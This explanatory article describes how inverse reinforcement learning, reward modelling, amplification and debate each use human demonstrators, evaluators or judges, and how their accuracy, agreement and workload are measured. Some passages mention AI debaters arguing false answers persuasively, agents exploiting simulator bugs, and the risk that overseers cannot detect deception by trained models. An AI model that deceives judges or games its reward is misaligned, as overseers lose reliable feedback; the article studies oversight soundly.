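# What demonstrating, evaluating, decomposing and judging ask of the people who train AI systems

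## The four jobs and how their demands are measured

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing, and for most useful work no computer program can supply one. A program can check who won a game of Go, but a legal summary or a plan for a bus network comes with no score, and the people who want one can rarely write down in full what would make it good. So developers take the signal from people. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want, has produced four families of methods for this, each of which gives people a different job. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task; in reward modelling, they evaluate finished results; in amplification, they split a hard question into smaller ones; and in debate, they judge between two opposing arguments.

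The jobs differ because the tasks differ in difficulty. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three levels. The easiest tasks are ones a person can do, such as labelling an image, and a system can learn them by copying people. The next level is tasks that a person cannot do but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot whose controls people find unnatural. In the hardest tasks, a proposed answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find alone. Amplification and debate are attempts to handle this last kind of task.

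One invented example can illustrate all four jobs. A drug company claims that its new drug prevents heart attacks, and cites a 200-page report of a clinical trial. The question is whether the report supports the claim, and the correct answer is no. The trial counted heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions as a single outcome, and the patients on the drug did better only because fewer of them were admitted to hospital. A table on page 140 shows this, but the summary on page 2 leaves it out.

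### What the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) begins with a demonstration. The person reads the report and writes the assessment, and the system receives a record of each step. An algorithm then infers a goal from the record. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, from observed, optimal behaviour. Developers can then train an agent by trial and error to score highly under that rule, including in situations the person never faced. Plain imitation copies the behaviour without inferring a goal. With the trial report, the algorithm would ideally infer that the person cared about what the trial actually measured, so that the agent looks for the equivalent of page 140 in the next report. But the same record also fits a person who was working through a checklist.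 Ng and Russell already treated it as a key issue that many goals can fit the same behaviour, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed for that reason.

In reward modelling, the person evaluates finished results, most often by comparing them in pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor picked the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the agent to score well on the model's predictions, and sent clips of the agent's new behaviour back to the contractors. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

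For the trial report, the person would read two assessments and pick one. One is fluent but repeats the summary, while the other is clumsy but cites page 140. The person writes nothing, but may have to open the report to choose well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base the method on the assumption that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. They concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where choosing between a bare "yes" and a bare "no" is the same as answering the question. They expect evaluation to be easier again when the user also wants an explanation, which the assessments here provide. Where evaluation is still too hard, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems that learned simpler tasks from human evaluation help the evaluator with the next task. For the trial report, one such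 system might list every outcome that the trial counted.

Amplification gives a person a question and a set of helpers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which the person poses a smaller question, a copy of the model answers it, and after a fixed number of rounds the person combines the answers into a reply to the original question. The model then learns to predict that reply directly. A separate model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that the person need not be there every time. Early in training the helpers' answers are useless, and the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone. As the model learns to answer those easy questions, the person can use its answers to work on harder ones.

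Someone decomposing the drug question might ask which events the trial counted as its outcome, then how many heart attacks occurred in each group, then whether a difference of that size could be due to chance. No one person has to read all 200 pages. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking in general can be divided this way among people who each see only their own part.

In debate, the person judges between two agents. Both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible. In the drug case, one debater says the claim holds and quotes the headline result. The other quotes the table on page 140. The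 first replies that staying out of hospital matters too, and the second responds that the claim was about heart attacks. The judge, who has not read the report, then decides. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an answer that is right half the time.

### Skill, knowledge, time and attention

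Each job draws on both skill at the task and knowledge of the subject, and a person can have one without the other. A cardiologist knows that fewer hospital admissions do not necessarily mean fewer heart attacks, yet may be bad at breaking the question into parts that a stranger could answer. A barrister may be practised at weighing two opposed accounts but not know what a combined outcome is. Irving and Askell (2019) saw the same split in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* when they looked for people to play the debaters. They noted that specialists in most fields have practice only in trying to tell the truth and may argue a false position badly.

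The time required varies widely between the jobs. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips, while Irving and Askell asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on a trial debate about quantum computing. Sustained attention is a separate demand from total time. A contractor who compares several thousand pairs may work for up to five hours in all, and has to judge the last pairs as carefully as the first. A debate judge has to follow one line of argument through a transcript of up to 3,000 words, and a lapse at the decisive statement can lead to a wrong verdict.

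### Five measures and their blind spots

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth. It is the closest measure to what a developer wants to know, but it is least available where it matters most because, as Irving and Askell point out, developers who had the right answers to a class of questions would train on them directly. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know and the participants do not, and have to assume that the result carries over to questions with no answer key. Sometimes the key is only the opinion of better-trained people. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that favour their own output when they grade text, tested its human raters on 210 examples that a more experienced team had labelled. The raters matched that team's labels 91% of the time on average, which is strictly a measure of agreement, not accuracy.

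Agreement is how often two people, or one person on two occasions, give the same answer. It needs no answer key, hence its popularity, but the figure depends heavily on the arithmetic. Some matches would occur by luck, and the statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists marked 568 points from human peer reviews as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, which is roughly what happens when both scientists mark nine points in ten as correct. Another correction for chance, Gwet's AC1, gave 0.81, so the same answers count as slight or almost perfect agreement depending on the formula.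 *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that raw agreement alone can overstate reliability. *Play Favorites* also reports the raw figure (all three raters agreed 81% of the time) because chance-corrected measures have known problems when most of the labels are alike. Both are right, so readers need to know how unevenly the answers were split to interpret an agreement figure.

The larger problem is that people can agree and still be wrong. Ten readers of the trial report who all stop at the summary on page 2 will agree perfectly. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a small real example in which two annotators scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. Their kappa was 0.902, about as high as such figures get. They scored every true match correctly but only 82.7% of the non-matches, so they got about one non-match in six wrong. The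 overall accuracy of 91.3% doesn't show that all the errors were on non-matches.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, distinguish reliability, which agreement can support, from validity, which is whether the labels are right. For training an AI system, whether the errors follow a pattern may matter more than how many there are. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that a learning system can tolerate a good deal of disagreement if it looks like random noise, but learns patterned disagreement as though it were real. Setting a threshold for kappa does not show which kind of disagreement a dataset contains.

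Response time is the time between a person seeing the material and answering. Although it is easy to record, it can be hard to interpret because a slow answer may come from care or from confusion. It also leaves out other people's work. In one of Irving and Askell's trials, the debaters could take back their moves, and the debate took many hours to finish, even if someone could read the result quickly.

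Cognitive load is the share of working memory that a task takes up. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured it in two ways while 144 people taught a simulated learner. Participants pressed a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, on the assumption that people react more slowly under higher load, and afterwards rated their mental effort from one to nine. The two measures disagreed. In a picture-labelling task, participants rated marking the parts of an image that best justified a caption as the hardest of four activities, but they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suspect that this activity's slower pace gave people more chances to attend to the circle. They did not report how accurate participants' answers were, so the study does not show whether higher load made the data worse.

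That study also asked for confidence in each answer, on a four-point scale with no neutral option. Asking for confidence adds only one question, but the ratings aren't evidence of correctness until someone checks them against ground truth. A person is well calibrated if, of the answers they hold with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges give probabilities for this reason. A judge who reports 50% after a muddled debate does little harm, but the researchers want to avoid judges who are confidently wrong in a way that a debater can learn to exploit.

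### Testing people before the machines exist

The experiments that introduced amplification and debate did not involve people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used a hand-written algorithm to decompose five toy problems, and said explicitly that the results provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. In the debate experiment of Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is encouraging for the debate game, but it doesn't show how well humans would judge. There was an obvious reason to leave people out at the time, because no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language.

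Irving and Askell argued that researchers can start now by having people play every role. Two humans debate and a third judges, with no machine learning involved. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long used a similar method in which a hidden person stands in for the machine, though the people in these debates don't need to be hidden. For the drug question, two doctors could argue opposite sides before a layperson. Running such a study well takes a social scientist's training in experimental design, which most AI researchers lack, and this is why the paper is titled "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". Irving and Askell worked out the case for debate but held that amplification, reward modelling and IRL need the same kind of study. They noted that the research group Ought already had teams of people splitting questions and reassembling the answers.

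People have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited capacity to think a problem through. Irving and Askell base their proposal on the expectation that these limits will harm people's answers more or less depending on how a question is asked. For example, people may answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less well than the same question asked in the light of a particular argument. Two of their informal trials illustrate how the format might matter. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson judging in the room picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater, unaware of this, never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge, including those who only read the transcript, identified the honest side. The two debates had different topics and only a handful of judges, and Irving and Askell decline to treat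 the transcripts as data.

Irving and Askell also set out what a proper test needs. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check, and neither side should be able to write out a complete proof within the word limit. Nothing in a debater's manner should reveal a lie. The drug report would meet these requirements fairly well, since the summary makes the wrong answer believable and a debater can quote page 140. But the requirements can conflict, because a doctor who knows enough to argue about trials may be very bad at lying. If so, the honest debater wins the experiment for a reason that would not hold against a trained AI debater. Irving and Askell worry most about this sort of one-sided error, in which a scheme passes when it should fail. They trust findings that one format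 beats another more than any absolute rate of success.

Researchers have since run many of these experiments, and AI systems can now do the debating. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no such gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still calls for experiments to find out whether human judges are good enough. It also identifies a difficulty that remains even with better debaters: imitating the gap between a person and a far more capable system. Experimenters usually do this by hiding information from the judge. Hiding the 200-page report from a layperson keeps them ignorant of its contents, but it doesn't make them face a debater who reasons and persuades much better than they can.

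## The case for demonstration, and what it asks of the demonstrator

Demonstration suits work that people can do but struggle to explain. An experienced reviewer who opens the drug company's trial report may turn straight to the table on page 140, and afterwards be unable to say what made them distrust the summary. They could try to write rules for the system instead, starting with "check what the trial counted as an outcome". That rule would expose the problem in this report but not in the next one, where the sickest patients dropped out before the end. If the system learns from a recording of the reviewer at work, nobody has to write such rules. Demonstration also requires little new from the reviewer, who can do their usual job without knowing anything about machine learning.

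A single demonstration can also tell a system more than a single rating. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why by treating both as choices. A person who rates one result against another chooses between two options, while a demonstrator chooses from everything they could have done. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, whereas a choice among 1,000 equally likely options conveys about ten. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the far side, their answer shows how they feel about the rug but not where they want the robot to go. If they demonstrate a path, they also show that they want it to reach the far side, because they could have stopped anywhere.

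The missing list of options is also a weakness. The algorithm has to assume which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can spoil the inference. For example, a reviewer who never opens an appendix may have judged it irrelevant or may not have known it was there.

### From behaviour to a goal

Early IRL algorithms assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Researchers soon moved to a model that allows for mistakes, in which better behaviour is more likely but not certain:

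P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward of that trajectory) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all possible trajectories

A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions, such as one path across the room. The number β (beta), the rationality coefficient, describes how reliably the person picks options with a higher reward. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for a result that is good enough. A person who will accept a result further below the best has a lower β.

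The simplest case has two options, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The chance of choosing A is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

An IRL algorithm runs this model backwards, inferring from the choice which rewards would have made it likely. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two goals, one that gives A the reward of 1 and one that gives it to B. If the person chooses A, an algorithm that assumes a β of 1 raises the probability that they want A to 73%, while one that assumes a β of 3 raises it to 95%.

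The assumption does harm when it overestimates the person's skill. Someone who wants A but has a β of only 1 will pick B by mistake 27% of the time. When they do, an algorithm that assumes a β of 3 assigns 95% probability to the wrong goal. With the correct β it would assign that goal only 73%, and the next demonstration could more easily correct the error. In this small example more data eventually fixes the problem, since the person picks A more often than B.

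More data won't help if the person's skill varies across the task. Suppose a reviewer makes the right choice 95% of the time when checking how many patients took part, but only 73% of the time when checking what the trial counted as an outcome, because that is harder. Both checks matter equally to the reviewer, so each has a reward of 1. An algorithm that assumes a β of 3 throughout can account for the 73% only by cutting the reward for the second check to a third, which wrongly implies that the reviewer cares less about outcomes. If it had overestimated the reviewer's skill by the same factor everywhere, all the rewards would have shrunk in proportion and kept their order of importance.

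Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true goal remains among the best explanations whatever β the algorithm assumes. The researchers therefore advise developers who cannot estimate β well to guess low.

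They also tried estimating β by telling people what goal to pursue and measuring how well they pursued it. In simulations, this helped with short-sighted demonstrators, who ignore distant consequences, but not with optimistic ones, who overrate the chance of a good outcome. Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals, on a board with slippery controls designed to make demonstrating hard. Fitting β to their behaviour improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

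Their simulations qualify the claim that a demonstration gives more information than a rating. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the simulated person had a high β, but less informative when β was low. A demonstrator with a low β picks almost at random from a huge set of options, many of which reveal nothing about the goal, while a comparison can leave those options out.

Long tasks make clumsiness hard to avoid. Ghosal and colleagues apply the formula to each action in turn, because nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance in an unpredictable world. Someone who makes 20 choices in a row and gets each right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

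The same formula covers inverse reward design, in which a person writes an approximate reward instead of performing the task. A developer might write "one point for every table cited". The algorithm treats this rule as evidence of what they want, on the assumption that it produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. It doesn't take the rule literally in situations they never considered, such as a report with 300 irrelevant tables.

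### How well people demonstrate

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) describes a learner that determines when it has enough demonstrations. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each candidate goal instead of settling on one. The learner calculates how much its current plan would lose under the goals that remain plausible, on a scale where 0 matches the best possible plan and 1 matches moving at random. It stops requesting demonstrations once the loss is below a chosen threshold with 95% confidence.

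Eleven people recruited on a university campus taught this learner two simulated tasks, with the threshold at 0.3. One was a gridworld, where an agent moves square by square towards a goal, and the other was a simple driving game. Participants received a goal or invented their own, then demonstrated what to do in one situation after another. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in the driving game. Some participants failed to follow rules they had just written.

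Even so, the learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrators in an earlier experiment, who never made a mistake. It stopped after demonstrations covering 22% of the situations in the gridworld and 25% of those in the driving game. The simulated demonstrators had shown the right move in situations drawn at random, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked the situations that would teach the learner most. An older mathematical guarantee would have required 180,451 demonstrations to reach the same threshold in a gridworld.

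A separate simulation suggests that the learner could cope with errors at this rate. The learner's judgement of when to stop remained over 95% accurate until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and it rarely stopped too early when fewer than about 20% were. This is reassuring if people's mistakes resemble the simulated ones, but less so if everyone makes mistakes in the same few difficult places.

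People who can do a task may not know which examples a learner needs. In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) had 18 people steer an agent to a fixed destination with a joystick. The agent already had a score for the task, so it used the demonstrations to speed up its practice, not to infer a goal. Everyone tried three arrangements. In one, they chose their own starting points and gave 60 demonstrations before training began. In another, the agent practised and handed over control for a few steps whenever it was uncertain, until the person had supplied about as many steps in total as in the 60 demonstrations. In the third, which Hou and colleagues designed, the agent requested 60 complete demonstrations, each from a starting point where it had recently been most uncertain.

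After each arrangement, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. They rated the mental demand of answering requests at 4.56 on average, against 9.06 for choosing their own starting points and 8.33 for taking over midway. The other scales showed no significant differences. The researchers also timed each arrangement from the start until the person had given everything required. Choosing freely took 2.2 times as long as answering requests, and taking over midway took 3.6 times as long. Short demonstrations can still take a long time to collect, because each handover rewound the task to an earlier moment and the person had to get reoriented.

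When participants chose their own starting points, they disagreed about what would help. Nine spread the points evenly, two picked them at random, and three began with evenly spread points and then switched to random ones. The other four looked for critical spots from which several routes were equally good. Agents trained on requested demonstrations reached expert performance with 42% fewer practice steps than agents trained on freely chosen ones. The two groups of agents also used different learning algorithms, so better examples may not explain the whole gap, but this difference doesn't affect the workload and timing results.

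These findings are compatible with those of Trinh and colleagues, whose participants did better than random selection, because Hou and colleagues' participants competed with a learner that could report where it was struggling. People seem to teach fairly well but still benefit from questions.

How a person gives a demonstration also affects its quality. An agent that learns only from good demonstrations may not know what to do after it makes a mistake, since its teacher was never in that situation. One remedy is to let the agent try the task and have a person label each situation with the action it should have taken. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In one condition, the students gave 60 demonstrations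 with a game controller. In the other, they gave 20, then watched the robot's attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done in 40 of them. The experiment took about two hours per person.

Robots that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those that also learned from corrections. In simulation, where an algorithm gave flawless corrections to a sufficiently flexible learner, the two methods had done equally well. The difference could have come from the robot's mistakes, which put it in positions that are complicated to recover from, or from the people giving the corrections.

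Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the robot and then label their own runs with the mouse. The two sets of controls should have matched, but their correlation was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. The students could perform the movements but could not reliably specify them while watching the runs, when they couldn't feel or see the effect of their inputs. This supports the basic argument for demonstration, that people can show what they cannot state, but it also means that developers can't assume someone who demonstrates a task well will be good at correcting it.

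### Hours at the controls

Most demonstrations for robots now come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with a game controller, a phone or a second pair of arms whose movements the robot copies. The amount of work varies widely. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) describes a robot that learned from 200 ordinary demonstrations of about a minute and a half each. In 50 further runs of about two minutes each, the operator watched the partly trained robot and took over when it needed help. The recordings total under seven hours. Unlike Laskey and colleagues' students, this operator corrected the robot by steering it and could see each correction take effect.

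At the other extreme, *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer's Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of collection across more than 20,000 tasks. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to collect that much. The team found that awkward controls, delays and a cramped workspace can add pauses, detours and small corrections to otherwise successful demonstrations. A human viewer may recognise that the operator paused to wait for a delayed camera image, but an algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is skilled may treat the pause as part of the task.

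Operators also perform differently from one another, and the same operator performs differently by the end of a shift. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reviews earlier research in which novices typically moved more slowly than experts, made more errors and gave less stable demonstrations. It proposes giving operators written feedback after each attempt so that they improve during data collection. This seems a better use of their time than discarding bad attempts later, though it depends on being able to recognise a bad attempt.

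*RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a dataset of demonstrations by two-armed robots, lists fatigue, inconsistent habits and momentary distraction among the threats to quality. The team rotates shifts and keeps the room quiet. At the end of each day, staff check a random sample of recordings and report any problems to the operators. Dedicated reviewers then watch the remaining videos and mark faults against twelve criteria, including unintended contact and irregular movement. A dataset of demonstrations can therefore also require a good deal of evaluation, and counting only the operators' hours understates the human work that went into it.

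Readers can learn little from the share of demonstrations that developers discard unless the developers also describe their standard. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a study of robots that sense contact, the researchers kept 397 of 400 demonstrations that an operator gave with a smartphone. A demonstration passed if the gripper had closed at least once and the robot had moved for at least five steps, so the filter would have let a clumsy one through. All three rejects were recordings in which the operator had paused the robot and never moved it.

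### Demonstrations in writing

For a language model, a demonstration is usually a written answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in 2022, is the standard example. A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, which it used to train the model further.

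This first stage was imitation, not IRL. It trains the model to make the writer's words more probable, however good or bad they are. If a contractor summarises the drug trial from page 2, the model learns to do the same. Nothing in the method corresponds to β, so developers have no setting that would make the training allow for mistakes.

The time it takes to write a demonstration depends mostly on how much the writer has to learn first. A contractor can answer "suggest five names for a café" in about a minute. Someone writing the assessment of the drug trial must first spend nearly seven hours reading the report, at two minutes a page. That is about as long as all the recordings for the toilet-cleaning robot combined.

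By 2025 some developers had models do much of the writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model for mathematical and logical reasoning, by trial and error, without first showing it any written demonstrations. Its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples. Many of these came from models, and people edited the output rather than writing the answers themselves.

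DeepSeek could leave so much to trial and error because a program can check the answer to a maths problem. There is no such program for the drug assessment. An editor who receives a fluent draft that repeats the summary has to know about page 140 to correct it, so editing takes less typing than writing from scratch but almost as much reading.

### Learning from someone who is not very good

An obvious objection to demonstration is that people can't demonstrate a task beyond their own ability. This is a strong objection to plain imitation, since a perfect copy of a mediocre performance is still mediocre. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) partly answers it, because an algorithm that can work out what the person was trying to do can look for a better way of doing it.

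To infer what a demonstrator wants, a system has to separate the person's goal from their skill. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as how well someone's choices serve their own objective. Its algorithm considers combinations of a goal and a skill level and finds those that best explain what the person did. A winding route could come from someone who wants to avoid the direct path, or from someone who wants to take it but steers badly. In simulation, algorithms that assumed the wrong skill level were more likely to infer the wrong preferences, especially when the demonstrators were not experts.

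The researchers then applied the method to recordings of people steering a robot through a simulated warehouse. Each person had first drawn their own rules on the floor plan, marking preferred one-way roads and areas the robot must not enter. Six people produced usable data, with one run each. The algorithm inferred how much each person cared about keeping the route short, avoiding the forbidden areas and following the roads, and then planned a near-perfect route for those preferences. Each planned route was shorter than the person's own. In the most striking case, the route fell from 176 steps to 110, and moves against the marked direction fell from 40 to zero.

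Whether the system outdid these people depends on whether it inferred their goals correctly, and there was no record of their true preferences to check against. For two of the six, it inferred that the roads did not matter at all, although they had drawn the roads themselves. One of them had gone the wrong way 23 times, and the system's planned route did so 37 times. The two may have stopped caring about the roads once they were driving, or they may have tried to follow them and failed. Another person's data fit either a skilled driver with no interest in the roads or an unskilled one with no interest in the forbidden areas. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues had only one run from each person, and in their simulations the estimates improved with more runs.

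Another approach, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts with flawed demonstrations ranked from worse to better. The algorithm can learn from the ranking what improvement looks like and continue in that direction until it outperforms the demonstrator. But someone has to rank the demonstrations, so the method requires human evaluation as well as demonstration.

Both approaches work best when the person knows what they want but executes it badly. The warehouse algorithm could straighten a route because everyone involved already knew that length mattered. It could consider only the three features its designers had given it, and the researchers acknowledge that a poor choice of features can leave behaviour unexplained. A reviewer who has never learned that a trial can combine several outcomes will show no concern for what the outcome contains. A system that infers that reviewer's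 goal perfectly and pursues it with superhuman skill will write the assessment faster and more cleanly, but will still miss page 140.

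## The case for evaluation, and what it asks of the evaluator

A reviewer who does not know that a trial can combine several outcomes cannot demonstrate a good assessment of the drug company's report, but they may recognise one. Suppose they compare an assessment that repeats the claim on page 2 with one that quotes the table on page 140 and explains why hospital admissions are not heart attacks. The second assessment supplies the idea the reviewer lacked, so they only have to follow it. The case for evaluation is that people can often recognise good work they could not produce. If so, a system trained on their evaluations can get further than one trained on their demonstrations.

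Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks of this kind, such as the robot's backflip, for which a person would struggle even to write a reward formula. About an hour of comparing clips was enough to teach a new behaviour such as the backflip or driving with the flow of traffic in a racing game. The contractors who compared clips for the standard test tasks were not experts, and got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On some tasks with a built-in score, an agent trained on people's choices beat one trained on the score, perhaps because people gave credit for progress before the agent earned any points.

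Leike and colleagues explain the advantage through credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a good outcome. Someone writing the drug assessment must know which of 200 pages to open and which figures to compare, while an evaluator looks at the finished text. The agent finds out by trial and error which steps produce texts that people prefer. Leike and colleagues therefore expect evaluation to take a system much further beyond human ability than demonstration usually can. They have in mind successes like a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which changed the course of the game but which no human would have recommended, so nobody could have demonstrated it. But an agent can also surprise people by exploiting a bug in its simulator, and telling the two kinds of surprise apart requires knowing what the user wanted.

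Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating is usually easier than producing, meaning that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. The last of these fits the drug report best, because the writer has to think of checking what the trial counted and the reader does not. If neither assessment mentions page 140, the benefit disappears, because noticing the omission takes the same insight as writing a good assessment would have. Leike and colleagues present the approach as a research direction and say that nobody can guarantee its success.

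### AI systems that help the evaluator

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for results that people cannot evaluate alone. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the first system learns only from unaided human evaluation. That system then helps people evaluate a second one that does something harder, and so on.

For the drug report, a person might first train a system to list the events that a trial counted as its outcome. They can evaluate these lists without help by checking a few against the page of each report that defines the outcome. With that system's help, they train a second one to check whether a summary's claims match the tables. They then use both systems to evaluate assessments of whole reports. When the fluent assessment states that the drug prevents heart attacks, the second system directs them to page 140, so they read one page instead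 of 200. At every stage, the person still compares results and chooses between them.

The person also depends on work they no longer check. If the first system leaves hospital admissions off its lists, the second may learn to accept summaries that hide them, and the person evaluating the final assessment will see nothing wrong. *AI Alignment* describes two difficulties with the method. The feedback may not be good enough to make the reward model accurate, and people may not be able to inspect the reward model and the agent well enough to prevent deception.

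Some evaluators already get a simple form of this help. Islam and Song (2026), in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, asked crowd workers to compare answers to questions about long videos. Each question concerned two segments of up to half an hour, and each answer ran to several paragraphs. An AI model found the moments in the video relevant to each sentence, and the interface underlined the places where the two answers differed. Of the workers' 456 ratings on 152 pairs, 93.0% favoured the better answer. The researchers knew which answer was better because another model had planted errors in the answers, with milder errors or none in the better one.

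The result is encouraging, but every worker had the model's help, so it doesn't show how much that help contributed. If the model had missed the decisive moment, the workers would have had little chance of noticing. They also had only one layer of help, from a model not trained on their evaluations.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each result a score, and the scores have to predict which of two results a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues used this formula:

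P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, still gives this formula as the common way to model comparisons. The formula is also the two-option case of the one for demonstrations, with β fixed at 1, so a lead of one point again gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

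Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a score has no meaning by itself. Evaluators who can only choose between two assessments can pick the less bad one, but they can't report that both are useless.

Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to the fluent assessment, which repeats the summary, and 0 to the clumsy one, which cites page 140. It predicts a 27% chance that the evaluator will pick the clumsy one. The evaluator looks up page 140 and picks the clumsy assessment. Training then raises that assessment's score and lowers the other's, each by an amount proportional to the probability the model had given to the evaluator picking the fluent one. That probability was 73%, so with a step size of 1, the clumsy assessment's score rises to 0.73 and the fluent one's falls to 0.27. The model now predicts a 61% chance that the evaluator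 will pick the clumsy one.

If the evaluator had not opened the report and had picked the fluent assessment, the choice would have roughly matched the model's prediction. The adjustment would be smaller, 0.27 each way, leaving scores of 1.27 and −0.27. The predicted chance that the fluent assessment wins would rise from 73% to 82%. A real reward model is a neural network that computes scores from the wording rather than storing one for each text, so a wrong label also tends to raise the scores of other fluent assessments that repeat a summary.

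Over many labels, the effect depends on how often evaluators are wrong. If 90% choose the clumsy assessment, its lead settles at 2.2 points, the gap that predicts 90%. If only 75% choose it, the lead shrinks to 1.1 points. The order is still right, but the agent has a weaker incentive to look at what a trial counted. If 60% read only the summary and choose the fluent assessment, that assessment ends up 0.4 points ahead, and another thousand labels from similar people won't correct the error.

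Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a result with a six-point lead should lose about once in 400 comparisons, so a contractor who presses the wrong key on such a pair causes almost the largest possible correction to the scores. With the allowance, the model gives each option at least a 5% chance, and the same slip causes a correction less than a twentieth as large. This protects the scores from random slips but not from evaluators who all overlook the same page.

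When contractors called two clips equal, the researchers counted half a vote for each, and they left out pairs the contractors could not compare.

### Reading, checking, weighing and choosing

With short material, most of the work is reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate from one to five how well captions described images. The same people also compared pairs of captioned images, and pairs of captions for a single image. A rating took 10.2 seconds on average and either kind of comparison about 9.5, so comparing was not clearly faster. Half of the participants took longer to compare two captions for one image than to rate. Since a comparison involves about twice as much reading, the researchers infer that the decision itself must be quicker. They also cite a study of paintings in which a comparison took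 10 seconds and a rating 27.

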